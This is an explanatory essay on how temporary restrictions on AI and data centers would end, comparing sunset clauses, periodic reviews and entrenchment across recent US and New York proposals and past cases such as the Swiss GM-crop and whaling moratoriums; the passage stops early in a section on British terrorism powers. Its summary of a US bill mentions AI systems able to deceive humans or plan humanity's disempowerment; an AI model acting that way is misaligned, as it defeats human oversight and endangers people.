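# Sunset clauses, periodic review and entrenchment in restrictions on AI

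## Temporary restrictions on AI and what would end them

A temporary restriction on artificial intelligence is a rule that forbids or limits some kind of AI for a fixed period or until some condition holds. Campaigners and lawmakers have proposed many since 2023, mostly arguing that companies are building powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. The proposals differ in what they would restrict and, less visibly, in how the restriction would end. Some would expire on a set date, while others would last until a specified event, which may never happen.

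Most proposed temporary restrictions would still allow tool AI, which does bounded tasks under human direction, such as reading medical scans or predicting the shapes of proteins. The usual target is general AI, which can do most cognitive work across fields and act on its own. Superintelligence goes further and far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The boundaries between these categories are unclear, because the same large language model can draft a hospital's letters and run a software project unsupervised. What each bill restricts therefore depends heavily on how it defines these terms.

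A restriction regime consists of the rules that forbid or limit a kind of AI and the bodies that enforce and revise them. The term covers both because an agency has staff and a budget and can outlive the worry that led a legislature to create it.

Lawmakers who want a rule to be temporary have two common devices. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A periodic review is a scheduled examination of whether a restriction is still justified. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, obliges the European Commission to review the law at intervals. A review's findings may have legal effect, or the reviewers may publish a report that nobody has to act on. The two devices can differ in their default outcome, which is what happens to the restriction if politicians are too busy, divided or reluctant to take a decision. A sunset clause ends the restriction by default,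 whereas a review with no legal effect leaves it in place.

Entrenchment is the process or legal device by which a rule becomes hard to change, whether or not its reasons still hold. Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend a constitution is a deliberate form of entrenchment. Ordinary rules can become entrenched without any such device if enough people come to depend on them, or if there are too many veto holders, meaning people, bodies or states that can each block a change by refusing it. For an ordinary American federal law, the House and the Senate are each veto holders, and so is the president unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override.

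### Bans that wait for a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. Its preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, contrasts AI tools with systems that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and the prohibition would apply only to the latter.

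The statement is an open letter and binds nobody, but its terms for ending the ban mark a change of approach. In March 2023 the institute had issued another open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Two and a half years later, the statement replaced the time period with two conditions, broad scientific consensus and public support. It does not specify how to measure either one, including how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would count them. Mowshowitz reported that in the organisers' own polling 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. This is evidence of support for imposing a ban, but there is no agreed figure for the support needed to lift one. Since the statement requires both conditions, the ban could continue if either the scientists or the public remained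 unconvinced. Some proposals to write such a ban into an international agreement allow for decades of waiting.

Eleven months after the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, when, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it did not yet have a number. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control.

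The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, and temporarily pause the development of "advanced AI". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, would also count. Matching humans across many fields is roughly what most people mean by general AI, so the permanent ban, read literally, would cover much of what other proposals would restrict only temporarily. Roll Call also reported a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological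 weapons. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

The bill's permanence is odd, given the reasons that some supporters gave. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future", which is an argument for a long ban that can be ended. The bill has no provision for ending the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it, as it could any statute.

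The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate someone to lead it, the Senate would have to confirm that person, and the staff would then have to write the rules. The sponsors' summary contains no deadline for any of these steps. A president who disliked AI regulation would therefore prolong the pause by refusing to staff the department. When the pause ended, it would give way to a licensing scheme with no end date, under which companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.

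### Pauses on data centers

Sanders had already introduced a different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) (S. 4214), on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models. The definition covers any site used to develop or operate AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the same day. As of June, Congress Docket's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed no further action.

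The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress enacts one or more laws that meet a long list of requirements, and one of those laws expressly ends it. The laws would have to make the government review and approve AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that the economic gains benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth. Future data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would have the right to refuse them. Some of these requirements have little to do with the dangers of AI, so even if Congress thought the technology was safe, it would still have to legislate on matters such as union labor to end the moratorium on its own terms.

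One Congress cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, though, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the requirements on the list. Defenders of the moratorium could cite the list in arguing against repeal, but the main obstacle would be the usual need for both chambers and the president to agree. The bill also orders the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, emissions, noise, wages and other matters. These reports would not serve as periodic reviews of the moratorium, because none of their listed contents concerns whether it is still justified, and no finding in them could end it.

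New York has gone further than Congress because it has a pause in force. A second pause is pending, and the two are easy to confuse.

The pause in force is an executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July 2026. According to MeriTalk SLG, it suspends state environmental permits for new or expanded data centers for up to one year. The order covers sites that can draw at least 50 megawatts and whose permit applications were incomplete when it took effect. It exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or research, and it does not affect local permits. During the year, officials are to write an environmental impact statement and a set of standards. Because it is an executive order, the governor can withdraw it early or replace it without the legislature's approval.

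The other text is a bill that the state legislature passed in June, before the order. It also contains a one-year moratorium, as King (2026) noted in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*. It would cover smaller sites than the order does, starting at 20 megawatts, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. On 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor's desk, and that upstate residents and environmental groups were urging Hochul to sign it. If signed, the bill would impose a moratorium that the governor could not lift alone.

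Other states have proposed more than they have enacted. By mid-July, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Industry seems to worry less about the length of New York's pause than about what may follow it. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Long and Webb that the industry's "real worry" was the precedent, not New York specifically.

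These pauses limit the construction of data centers, not what AI can do. A company can keep training models in its existing data centers or build new ones in another state, and better software can make a model more capable on the same chips. A national halt to construction would probably slow AI after some years by limiting computing power, but a one-year pause in one state will have little effect. Hochul's stated concerns were electricity bills and natural resources, which ordinary standards can address, so the end of the New York pause will reveal little about whether politicians would lift a ban on general AI at the right time. The pause still belongs in the comparison because it has an end date, which almost no restriction on AI capabilities has, and because anyone can check whether officials finish their standards before then.

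### A restriction on regulators

The last text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, applies a sunset clause to a limit on state regulation of AI, rather than to a limit on AI itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Under one section, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law that specifically regulates the development of AI models (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws would still apply. Lawyers call this preemption, and it would leave developers freer, at least from state regulation.

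The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a ban on state laws that would end three years after enactment. It mentions no such limit on the new federal duties for large developers, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring outside auditors. If Congress did nothing for three years, those duties would stay and the states would get their powers back, so developers would face more regulation than before. Congress could also extend the ban. Another section of the same draft would extend the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability, from 2025 to 2035.

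The draft has gone no further in that form. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced to the June draft. Its preemption is also narrower. BillTrack50 summarised it as blocking new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The House referred the bill to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed nothing further as of early September. Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

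### The endings compared

The table treats each text as if it were in force, although only Hochul's order is. The two halves of the superintelligence bill have separate rows.

| Measure and legal form | What ends the restriction | Who must act | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 (open letter) | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Scientists and the public; no named body decides | The ban continues |
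| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the ban (federal bill) | Nothing in the bill; only repeal | Congress and the president | The ban continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause (same bill) | A new department is running, with safety rules and model reviews | Congress, the president and the department's staff | The pause continues |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 (federal bill in committee) | New laws that meet the listed requirements, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress and the president | The moratorium continues |
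| New York governor's pause, July 2026 (executive order in force) | The passage of at most one year | Nobody, though the governor can end it early | The pause lapses by July 2027 |
| New York legislature's pause (bill passed in June 2026, unsigned on 2 December) | The passage of one year | Nobody | The pause lapses |
| House draft on state AI laws, June 2026 (discussion draft) | The passage of three years from enactment | Nobody | States may again regulate AI development |

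The restrictions aimed at AI itself all continue by default, while those with end dates apply to buildings or state governments. This is probably because someone who fears a catastrophe has no reason to expect the danger to end by a particular date, whereas an official who needs time to write permit standards can roughly estimate how long the work will take.

### Two ways to get the ending wrong

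A restriction can last too long if the danger passes, or proves smaller than people feared, and the rule stays in place. People then lose the benefits the forbidden systems would have provided, except those that tool AI can supply instead. Some politicians would add a strategic harm. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium on data centers would hand AI over to China. On that view, each extra month of restriction does further harm.

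A restriction can also end while the danger remains. If Scholz is right that the most likely result of the present course is an existential catastrophe, nobody may be able to correct this error. A ban with a fixed end date can lapse too soon through inattention alone, and a pointless ban with no end date can continue for years in the same way. For preemption, the harms are reversed. Keeping the House draft's bar on state laws too long would leave a danger without state regulation, while ending it too soon would expose developers to differing state rules that may do no good.

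People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a restriction ended too early or too late. Someone who never believed in the risk will think any restriction has already lasted too long, and someone who thinks that nobody can make superintelligence safe will call every end premature. For people between those positions, the length of a restriction is a trade-off, because a shorter one is less likely to last after the reason for it is gone but more likely to end while the danger remains. To reduce both risks at once, whoever decides would need good evidence, when the time comes, about whether the danger is still there, and the power to act on that evidence.

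## How an expiry date changes who has to win the vote

Until its end date, a law with a sunset clause works like any other law. To keep it past that date, its supporters have to win a vote, whereas supporters of a permanent law only have to stop others from repealing it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that the two kinds of law formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. He thought this difference matters a great deal because passing legislation takes so much effort.

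### From enactment to lapse

Lawmakers may write an end date into a law, sometimes because hesitant members will accept a restriction for three years but not indefinitely. Someone then has to track that date. In Australia, where many regulations expire after ten years, the Attorney-General must give both houses of Parliament a list of expiring regulations about 18 months before they lapse, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*.

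A review may come next. Texas has an unusually thorough one, which it applies to state agencies rather than single rules. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* sets out the steps. The agency writes a self-assessment, and the commission's staff study its work for three to eight months. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on whether the agency should continue. Its recommendations go to the legislature as a bill. If the bill passes, the agency typically gets another 12 years. If it fails, the agency keeps its full powers for one year while it winds up its affairs.

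Lawmakers can also amend a law when they renew it, or make it permanent. Many sunset clauses require no review, so a restriction can lapse or continue without anyone checking whether the danger still exists.

### A chamber that needs 60 votes

Suppose a chamber has 100 members and needs 60 votes to pass anything, much as the US Senate does for most bills. Fifty-five members want to keep a restriction on general AI and 45 want it gone. If the restriction is permanent, it survives, because its 45 opponents would need 60 votes to repeal it. But if it is about to expire, its 55 supporters need 60 votes to renew it, so it lapses.

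Opponents can repeal a permanent law once its support has fallen to 40, and supporters can renew an expiring one if they have at least 60. With 41 to 59 supporters, neither side can pass anything, so a permanent law stays in force and an expiring one lapses. Requiring 67 votes would widen this range to between 34 and 66, while requiring only 51 would narrow it to a 50–50 tie. In general, if passing anything takes *q* votes out of *n*, neither side can act when the number of supporters is more than *n* − *q* and less than *q*.

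A restriction that passed with exactly 60 votes will lapse at its end date if it has lost a single supporter. Without an end date, it would survive until it had lost 20. People who worry that a ban on general AI will outlive its reasons therefore have reason to prefer an end date, while those who worry that the danger will outlast the public's attention have reason to prefer a permanent law. Either default can defeat a majority. With an end date, the 55 members in the example lose a restriction they want. If the numbers were reversed, 55 opponents would be unable to repeal a permanent one.

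The arithmetic leaves out bargaining. Supporters of the expiring restriction are only five votes short, and they might win those votes by narrowing the definition of a forbidden system or exempting more research. Opponents of a permanent restriction would have to win over 15 members. An expiry date may therefore lead to a weaker restriction more often, and a complete lapse less often, than expected from the vote counts alone.

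Real legislatures also have several veto holders. In the First Congress, some members thought a tax on imports needed no end date, since a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied, as Gersen recounts, that the president or a single house could block the repeal, and James Madison's proposal for an end date won. The same holds for a federal ban on AI. A president who favoured a permanent ban could veto its repeal but could not use a veto to extend an expiring one. A president who opposed the ban could veto its renewal.

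### Costs, control and learning

Gersen divides the effort that a law demands into enactment costs, which legislators bear each time they pass it, and maintenance costs, which come from later attempts to repeal, amend or defend it. A temporary law is usually easier to pass at first, but someone has to pass it again. If enactment costs were all that mattered, a temporary law would take less effort overall when

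*E*ₜ + δᵏ*R* < *E*ₚ

where *E*ₜ and *E*ₚ are the costs of first passing the temporary and the permanent law, *R* is the cost of renewal after *k* years, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that legislators give to a cost one year away. Take some invented figures: 100 units of effort for the permanent law, 70 for the temporary one, 60 for renewal and a δ of 0.9. With a three-year term the temporary law costs about 114 units, and with a ten-year term about 91.

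Maintenance costs can reverse this result. Opponents of a law with a year left to run will usually wait for it to expire rather than campaign for repeal. However, Congress repealed the federal Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term. When the end date is far off, everyone should behave as though the law were permanent. Gersen concludes that neither form always has lower costs. For AI, this suggests that lobbying over a two-year ban would concentrate around its expiry, while a ten-year ban would face repeal attempts from the start.

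An end date also gives the legislators who set it some control over their successors' agenda. In 1992, about 56% of congressional committee chairs faced significant limits on their agendas because laws were about to expire. But the original majority risks having a later one rewrite its law. That majority also gains some protection against an agency that drifts from what Congress wanted, since the agency's powers come up for a vote. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, by Baugus and Bose, similarly describes sunset laws as a key tool for legislatures facing a dominant executive.

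Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that they let lawmakers learn. After a frightening event, voters often overestimate a new risk and politicians feel they must act. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more, so Gersen favours making laws on newly recognised risks temporary by default. But if the first decision was right, lawmakers must spend effort renewing the law, and opponents get a scheduled chance to end it.

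Lawmakers may also ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts more generally that sunset clauses give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Companies may also behave differently because a law is temporary. An AI company that expected a two-year ban to lapse would probably keep its engineers and chips ready, so the ban's cost over those two years would be a poor guide to the cost of a permanent one. Gersen expects temporary laws to work better when the missing information comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. Some research on controlling advanced AI fits this description, but some may require experiments on the systems that a ban would forbid.

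### Variants of the clause

The simplest sunset clause has a fixed end date, after which only a new law can restore the rule. The House draft's three-year bar on state AI laws would have worked this way.

Another version allows one extension without a new law. If a statute let a regulator extend the restriction once for two years, the restriction in the 55–45 chamber would survive its first end date and lapse at the second. The extension would allow time to finish a late review but still force a vote eventually.

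If a restriction can be extended any number of times, whoever can grant the extensions decides how long it lasts. President Trump's April 2025 order on energy regulations directed agencies to attach expiry dates, which could be extended repeatedly after public comment by up to five years each time, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025). The order also exempted permitting programs authorised by statute, as Resources' *If/Then* noted. An AI restriction on the same terms could last as long as its regulator wished. Queensland, Australia, can prolong a regulation's exemption from expiry while the law behind it is under review. Parliament must then receive a report on when the minister expects the review to end, a sensible safeguard against a review that never finishes.

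A sunset clause can also end an agency but leave its rules in force. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* describes how the state legislature let the Lottery Commission expire in 2025 by not passing the bill to continue it, but moved the lottery to another department. A similar expiry could make an AI restriction stricter. If the department proposed in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act expired while companies still needed its approval to release a system, no one could give that approval, and the licensing scheme would become a ban. But companies might ignore the requirement if no one enforced it.

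Legislators can also put a renewal into a budget that has to pass. Congress already decides about a third of federal spending year by year, which Gersen regards as a form of temporary law. Suppose ten of the 45 opponents in the example would rather accept the AI restriction than shut down the government. A budget containing the renewal would then get 65 votes, while the renewal alone would get 55. Bundling so gives much of the power to whoever drafts the budget. If the drafters left the renewal out, supporters would have to threaten to block the whole budget to save the restriction.

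In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes tying a regulation's expiry to a later check of its costs and benefits by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, starting with a pilot study. This would work better for rules with measurable effects than for a ban on superintelligence, whose main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe. Inspectors would have no direct way to tell whether the ban had prevented one.

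### What general sunset laws have done

The longest record comes from American states that put many agencies on a schedule of expiry and review. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, popularised the idea after failing to reform the state's regulators, and Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. By 1982, 36 states had one, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). A federal version passed the Senate 87–1 in 1978 but never became law.

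According to figures Daniels collected in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, states ended 271 boards and agencies in the first six years, but only about 325 in total by January 1989. The early reviews probably removed the easy cases. Closing many agencies did not always mean less government, since Florida ended 90 and created 104.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the process, for reasons that included its cost, heavy lobbying and disappointment at how few agencies closed. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reported that South Carolina repealed its law in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active laws, at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs, and another six that were hard to classify. But the Knee Regulatory Research Center's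 *There Goes the Sun* (2026) found that broad reviews had become more popular over the past two decades.

Most of the states that had abandoned sunset review by 1990 had part-time legislators with little professional staff, who struggled to carry out the reviews. A legislature without its own technical staff could have the same trouble reviewing a restriction on AI, and would depend on what the regulator and the companies told it.

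Texas kept its system, although the legislature nearly abolished the Sunset Advisory Commission in 1993. By the commission's count, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, abolishing 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 while moving or merging their functions. About 7% of reviews ended in outright abolition, and roughly five in six left the agency or program in existence. Some agencies have been reviewed more than once, so these are not shares of all Texas agencies.

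The expiry dates may have had an effect despite the high survival rate. A default decides the outcome only when neither side can win a vote, and few legislators want to let the state's prison department expire. The threat of expiry can also lead to changes short of abolition. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. A ban on general AI would probably divide legislators far more than the typical Texas agency does, so it could easily lapse even though most of those agencies were renewed.

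Sunset laws can end substantial regulations even when the regulated industry defends them. In 1980 Florida's controls on which trucking companies could operate, and what they could charge, expired under the state's sunset law even though the truckers' association lobbied to keep them. Critics have said that sunset laws only remove rules that hardly anyone would defend, and the Texas record partly supports this criticism. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the Texas process ended 68 types of license, registration and permit, in fields such as guard dog training.

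Two statistical studies are more favourable to sunset laws. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. This finding supports sunset provisions only if the rules that lapsed were no longer needed. A lapsed AI restriction would count as a success by this measure even if the danger remained.

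The other study, by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, associated sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years, which is too large to take at face value. Quandt's Archbridge Institute summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, acknowledges that the average effect shrinks when poorly matched states are excluded. The finding that gains fade after about five years is more believable because it fits the slowdown in closures. Quandt suggests that agencies learned to survive review.

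In Australia, many regulations end automatically ten years after registration, on the next 1 April or 1 October, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) explains. The government must replace any it still needs before then. Seven sets of rules on private health insurance are due to expire in 2027, and Catholic Health Australia's *Consultation on the Remaking of Private Health Insurance Instruments* (2026) notes that officials must remake any they want to keep because they cannot extend them. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2015) exempts some kinds of regulation.

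The Australian deadline changes the politics much less than the 60-vote example suggests. Ministers and agencies make most of these regulations under powers Parliament has given them, so they can remake one without first winning a vote, although Parliament can often strike it down afterwards. The deadline mainly forces officials to review old rules, and it is unclear how many they let expire as a result.

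A similar deadline could help with the technical parts of an AI restriction, such as the amount of computing power above which a model needs a license. An agency would have to reconsider the figure every few years while the statute stayed in force. But if officials missed the date, the statute might have no threshold, and the restriction could fail through an oversight.

### Donations and repeated lobbying

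Expiry dates also let legislators seek favours in return for renewal. The law and economics scholar Fred McChesney used the term "rent extraction" for politicians threatening to take away something valuable and collecting donations or other favours for leaving it alone. When a tax break expires every two years, legislators don't have to voice the threat, because the benefit ends unless they renew it. Rebecca Kysar has made a similar criticism of expiring tax provisions. On this view, firms pay repeatedly for the same benefit, and the money and time they spend on lobbying produce nothing of value.

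Legislators could collect donations from both sides before every renewal of a restriction on AI. Companies that wanted to build general AI would have a reason to donate in the hope that the restriction lapsed, as would any that profited from it and wanted it to continue.

Gersen replies that a shorter law is worth less, so interest groups will pay less for it. If a law benefits a company by *v* each year, and δ is again the weight given to a year's delay, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) and a law lasting *k* years is worth *v*(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). With a δ of 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v* and a three-year law 2.71*v*. A company that expects to pay 2.71*v* every three years, indefinitely, faces payments worth 10*v* today, the same as a single payment for the permanent law.

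The calculation assumes that lobbying has no fixed costs. In practice a company has to hire lobbyists and build a coalition each time, so the critics are right that repeated expiry multiplies those costs. Gersen adds that lower prices could let in smaller groups that a single expensive contest would have shut out, though the added competition might increase the total waste. He calls such estimates highly speculative.

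Some evidence from outside tax law supports the critics. Intensive lobbying was one reason states gave up their sunset reviews. The Texas Public Policy Foundation complained that special interests had used the state's sunset process to make government larger. It blamed the rule that an agency ends unless its bill passes, and wanted the legislature to repeal that rule.

Defenders also argue that repeated votes should make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish anyone who misled them last time. Gersen's own case study offers little support for this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers asked Congress for a federal guarantee against terrorism losses. They testified that private markets could readily insure natural disasters but not terrorism, although parts of the industry had sought a similar guarantee for natural disasters in each of the three previous Congresses.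 Congress passed the guarantee for three years, then renewed it on less generous terms with another end date. AI developers likewise know more about their products than legislators do, and an expiry date gives them a reason to reveal only what helps them win the next vote.

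## What happened when temporary bans came up for renewal

An end date helps a restriction's opponents only if its supporters cannot win the renewal vote. In several well-documented cases, supporters won every one, sometimes for decades and sometimes after the original reason for the restriction had weakened.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

In November 2005, almost 56% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that environmental, consumer and farming groups had proposed the ban, and that the government and parliament had recommended a no vote. Campaigners said GM produce served neither consumers nor Swiss farmers, and that a pause would give farmers time to improve organic methods. The ban did not cover research. According to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by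 the federal biosafety committee (SECB), it also does not apply to field trials or to GM food and animal feed.

Days after the vote, the government commissioned a research programme, NRP 59, to study the benefits and risks of the crops. SNSF's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* gives the programme's budget as 12 million francs and its research period as 2007 to 2011. The ban was due to expire in November 2010, before the results were ready, so the government asked for three more years to let the scientists finish "without political pressure", as the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”* put it. Parliament agreed to the extension.

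The findings came out in August 2012. Eleven of the programme's 30 projects examined environmental risks, and none found harm to beneficial organisms, microorganisms or soil fertility, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. Three reviews covering more than 1,000 foreign studies had similar results. The programme also found that the GM crops then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, because the cost of keeping GM and ordinary harvests apart would cancel any gain.

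Parliament extended the ban on GM crops again that year, to the end of 2017. Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, had proposed the extension in February, six months before the NRP 59 report, and 121 of the 200 members of the lower house had backed it. TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* described why the report changed so little. Greenpeace objected that the researchers had only reviewed existing studies on human health, many of them too short to detect slow effects and some funded by industry. The farmers' union wanted crops that made ecological, agricultural and economic sense, and said GM crops did not. Only a quarter of consumers were willing to eat them. The report had mostly answered doubts about safety, but many of the ban's supporters had other reasons for wanting it.

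Later extensions had new justifications. *Government approves GMO ban extension* (Chandrasekhar, 2016) reports that in 2016 the government wanted time to debate special zones for GM crops. The ban continued to 2021. Parliament then extended it to 2025 and gave the government until mid-2024 to draft an approval system for plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from another species. The government missed that deadline, partly because it was waiting to see what the European Union would do.

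In *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), the lower house's Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur proposed extending Switzerland's genetic engineering moratorium by two years to cover the delay. It held no public consultation, on the grounds that everyone's position was already known. It also found that the ban had so far had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, though the United States and Canada had called the previous extension protectionist. The government asked for five years instead, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Swissinfo reported no votes against in the upper house, so the ban, originally set for five years, will now last at least 25.

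The next renewal may be harder. In June 2026 the EU decided to treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones. In *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026), the industry association scienceindustries called Switzerland's rules the most restrictive in Europe and complained that the government's draft law would make the new techniques much harder to use. Schuller (2026) reported in *Gentech* that groups opposed to GM food are demanding import checks and labels. Bruno Studer, a plant breeder who favours looser rules, said in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that the debate has moved from health and environmental risks to patents, market concentration and consumer choice.

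Switzerland could renew its ban easily because few people lost much from it. A ban on general AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, so they would fight each renewal much harder than the Swiss biotech industry did. An AI ban would also have the same timing problem as the Swiss one. If the research meant to inform a decision takes longer than the ban, lawmakers have to extend the ban or decide without the results.

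### Commercial whaling

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* explains that scientists lacked the data to set safe limits and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable.

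The clause provided for a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which governments would consider other limits, but it set no end date (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010). Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, one more vote in favour than it needed, and under the same rule just over a quarter of the voting members could then keep it in place.

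By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had estimated that the Antarctic held about 760,000 minke whales, while blue whales remained a small fraction of their former number. They had also designed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates catch limits from past catches and population surveys, allows for errors in both, and sets a limit of zero for any stock below 54% of its estimated size before whaling. The commission accepted the draft specification in 1992, as the IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) recounts, but did not use it. The chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993.

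Governments wanted a system of inspectors and observers in place before using the procedure. The IWC (1999) still listed that system as unfinished, and the IWC's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) records another attempt to complete it. The commission has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch. The demand for inspectors was reasonable, because in 1993 Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had secretly killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they had reported. But many governments opposed commercial whaling however well it was policed, and had little reason to finish rules that would allow it to resume.

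In 2024 the commission's members still backed the ban on commercial whaling, by 37 votes to 12, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, a report by the campaign group EIA. Antigua and Barbuda proposed ending the ban that year but withdrew the proposal, saying it would try again in 2026, Digital Journal reported. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway and Iceland also hunt whales.

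Of these cases, whaling is the closest to the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which makes lifting a ban conditional on scientific consensus and public support. The whaling scientists largely met the technical condition, but political agreement never followed. However, governments can cut a whaling quota if a stock starts to fall, while lifting a ban on superintelligence too early might be irreversible. This is a reason to accept a higher risk of an AI ban lasting too long.

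### Britain's temporary terrorism powers

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), let ministers exclude suspects from Great Britain, and let the police hold people for up to seven days without charge, five of them on a minister's authority. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved an order to continue them.

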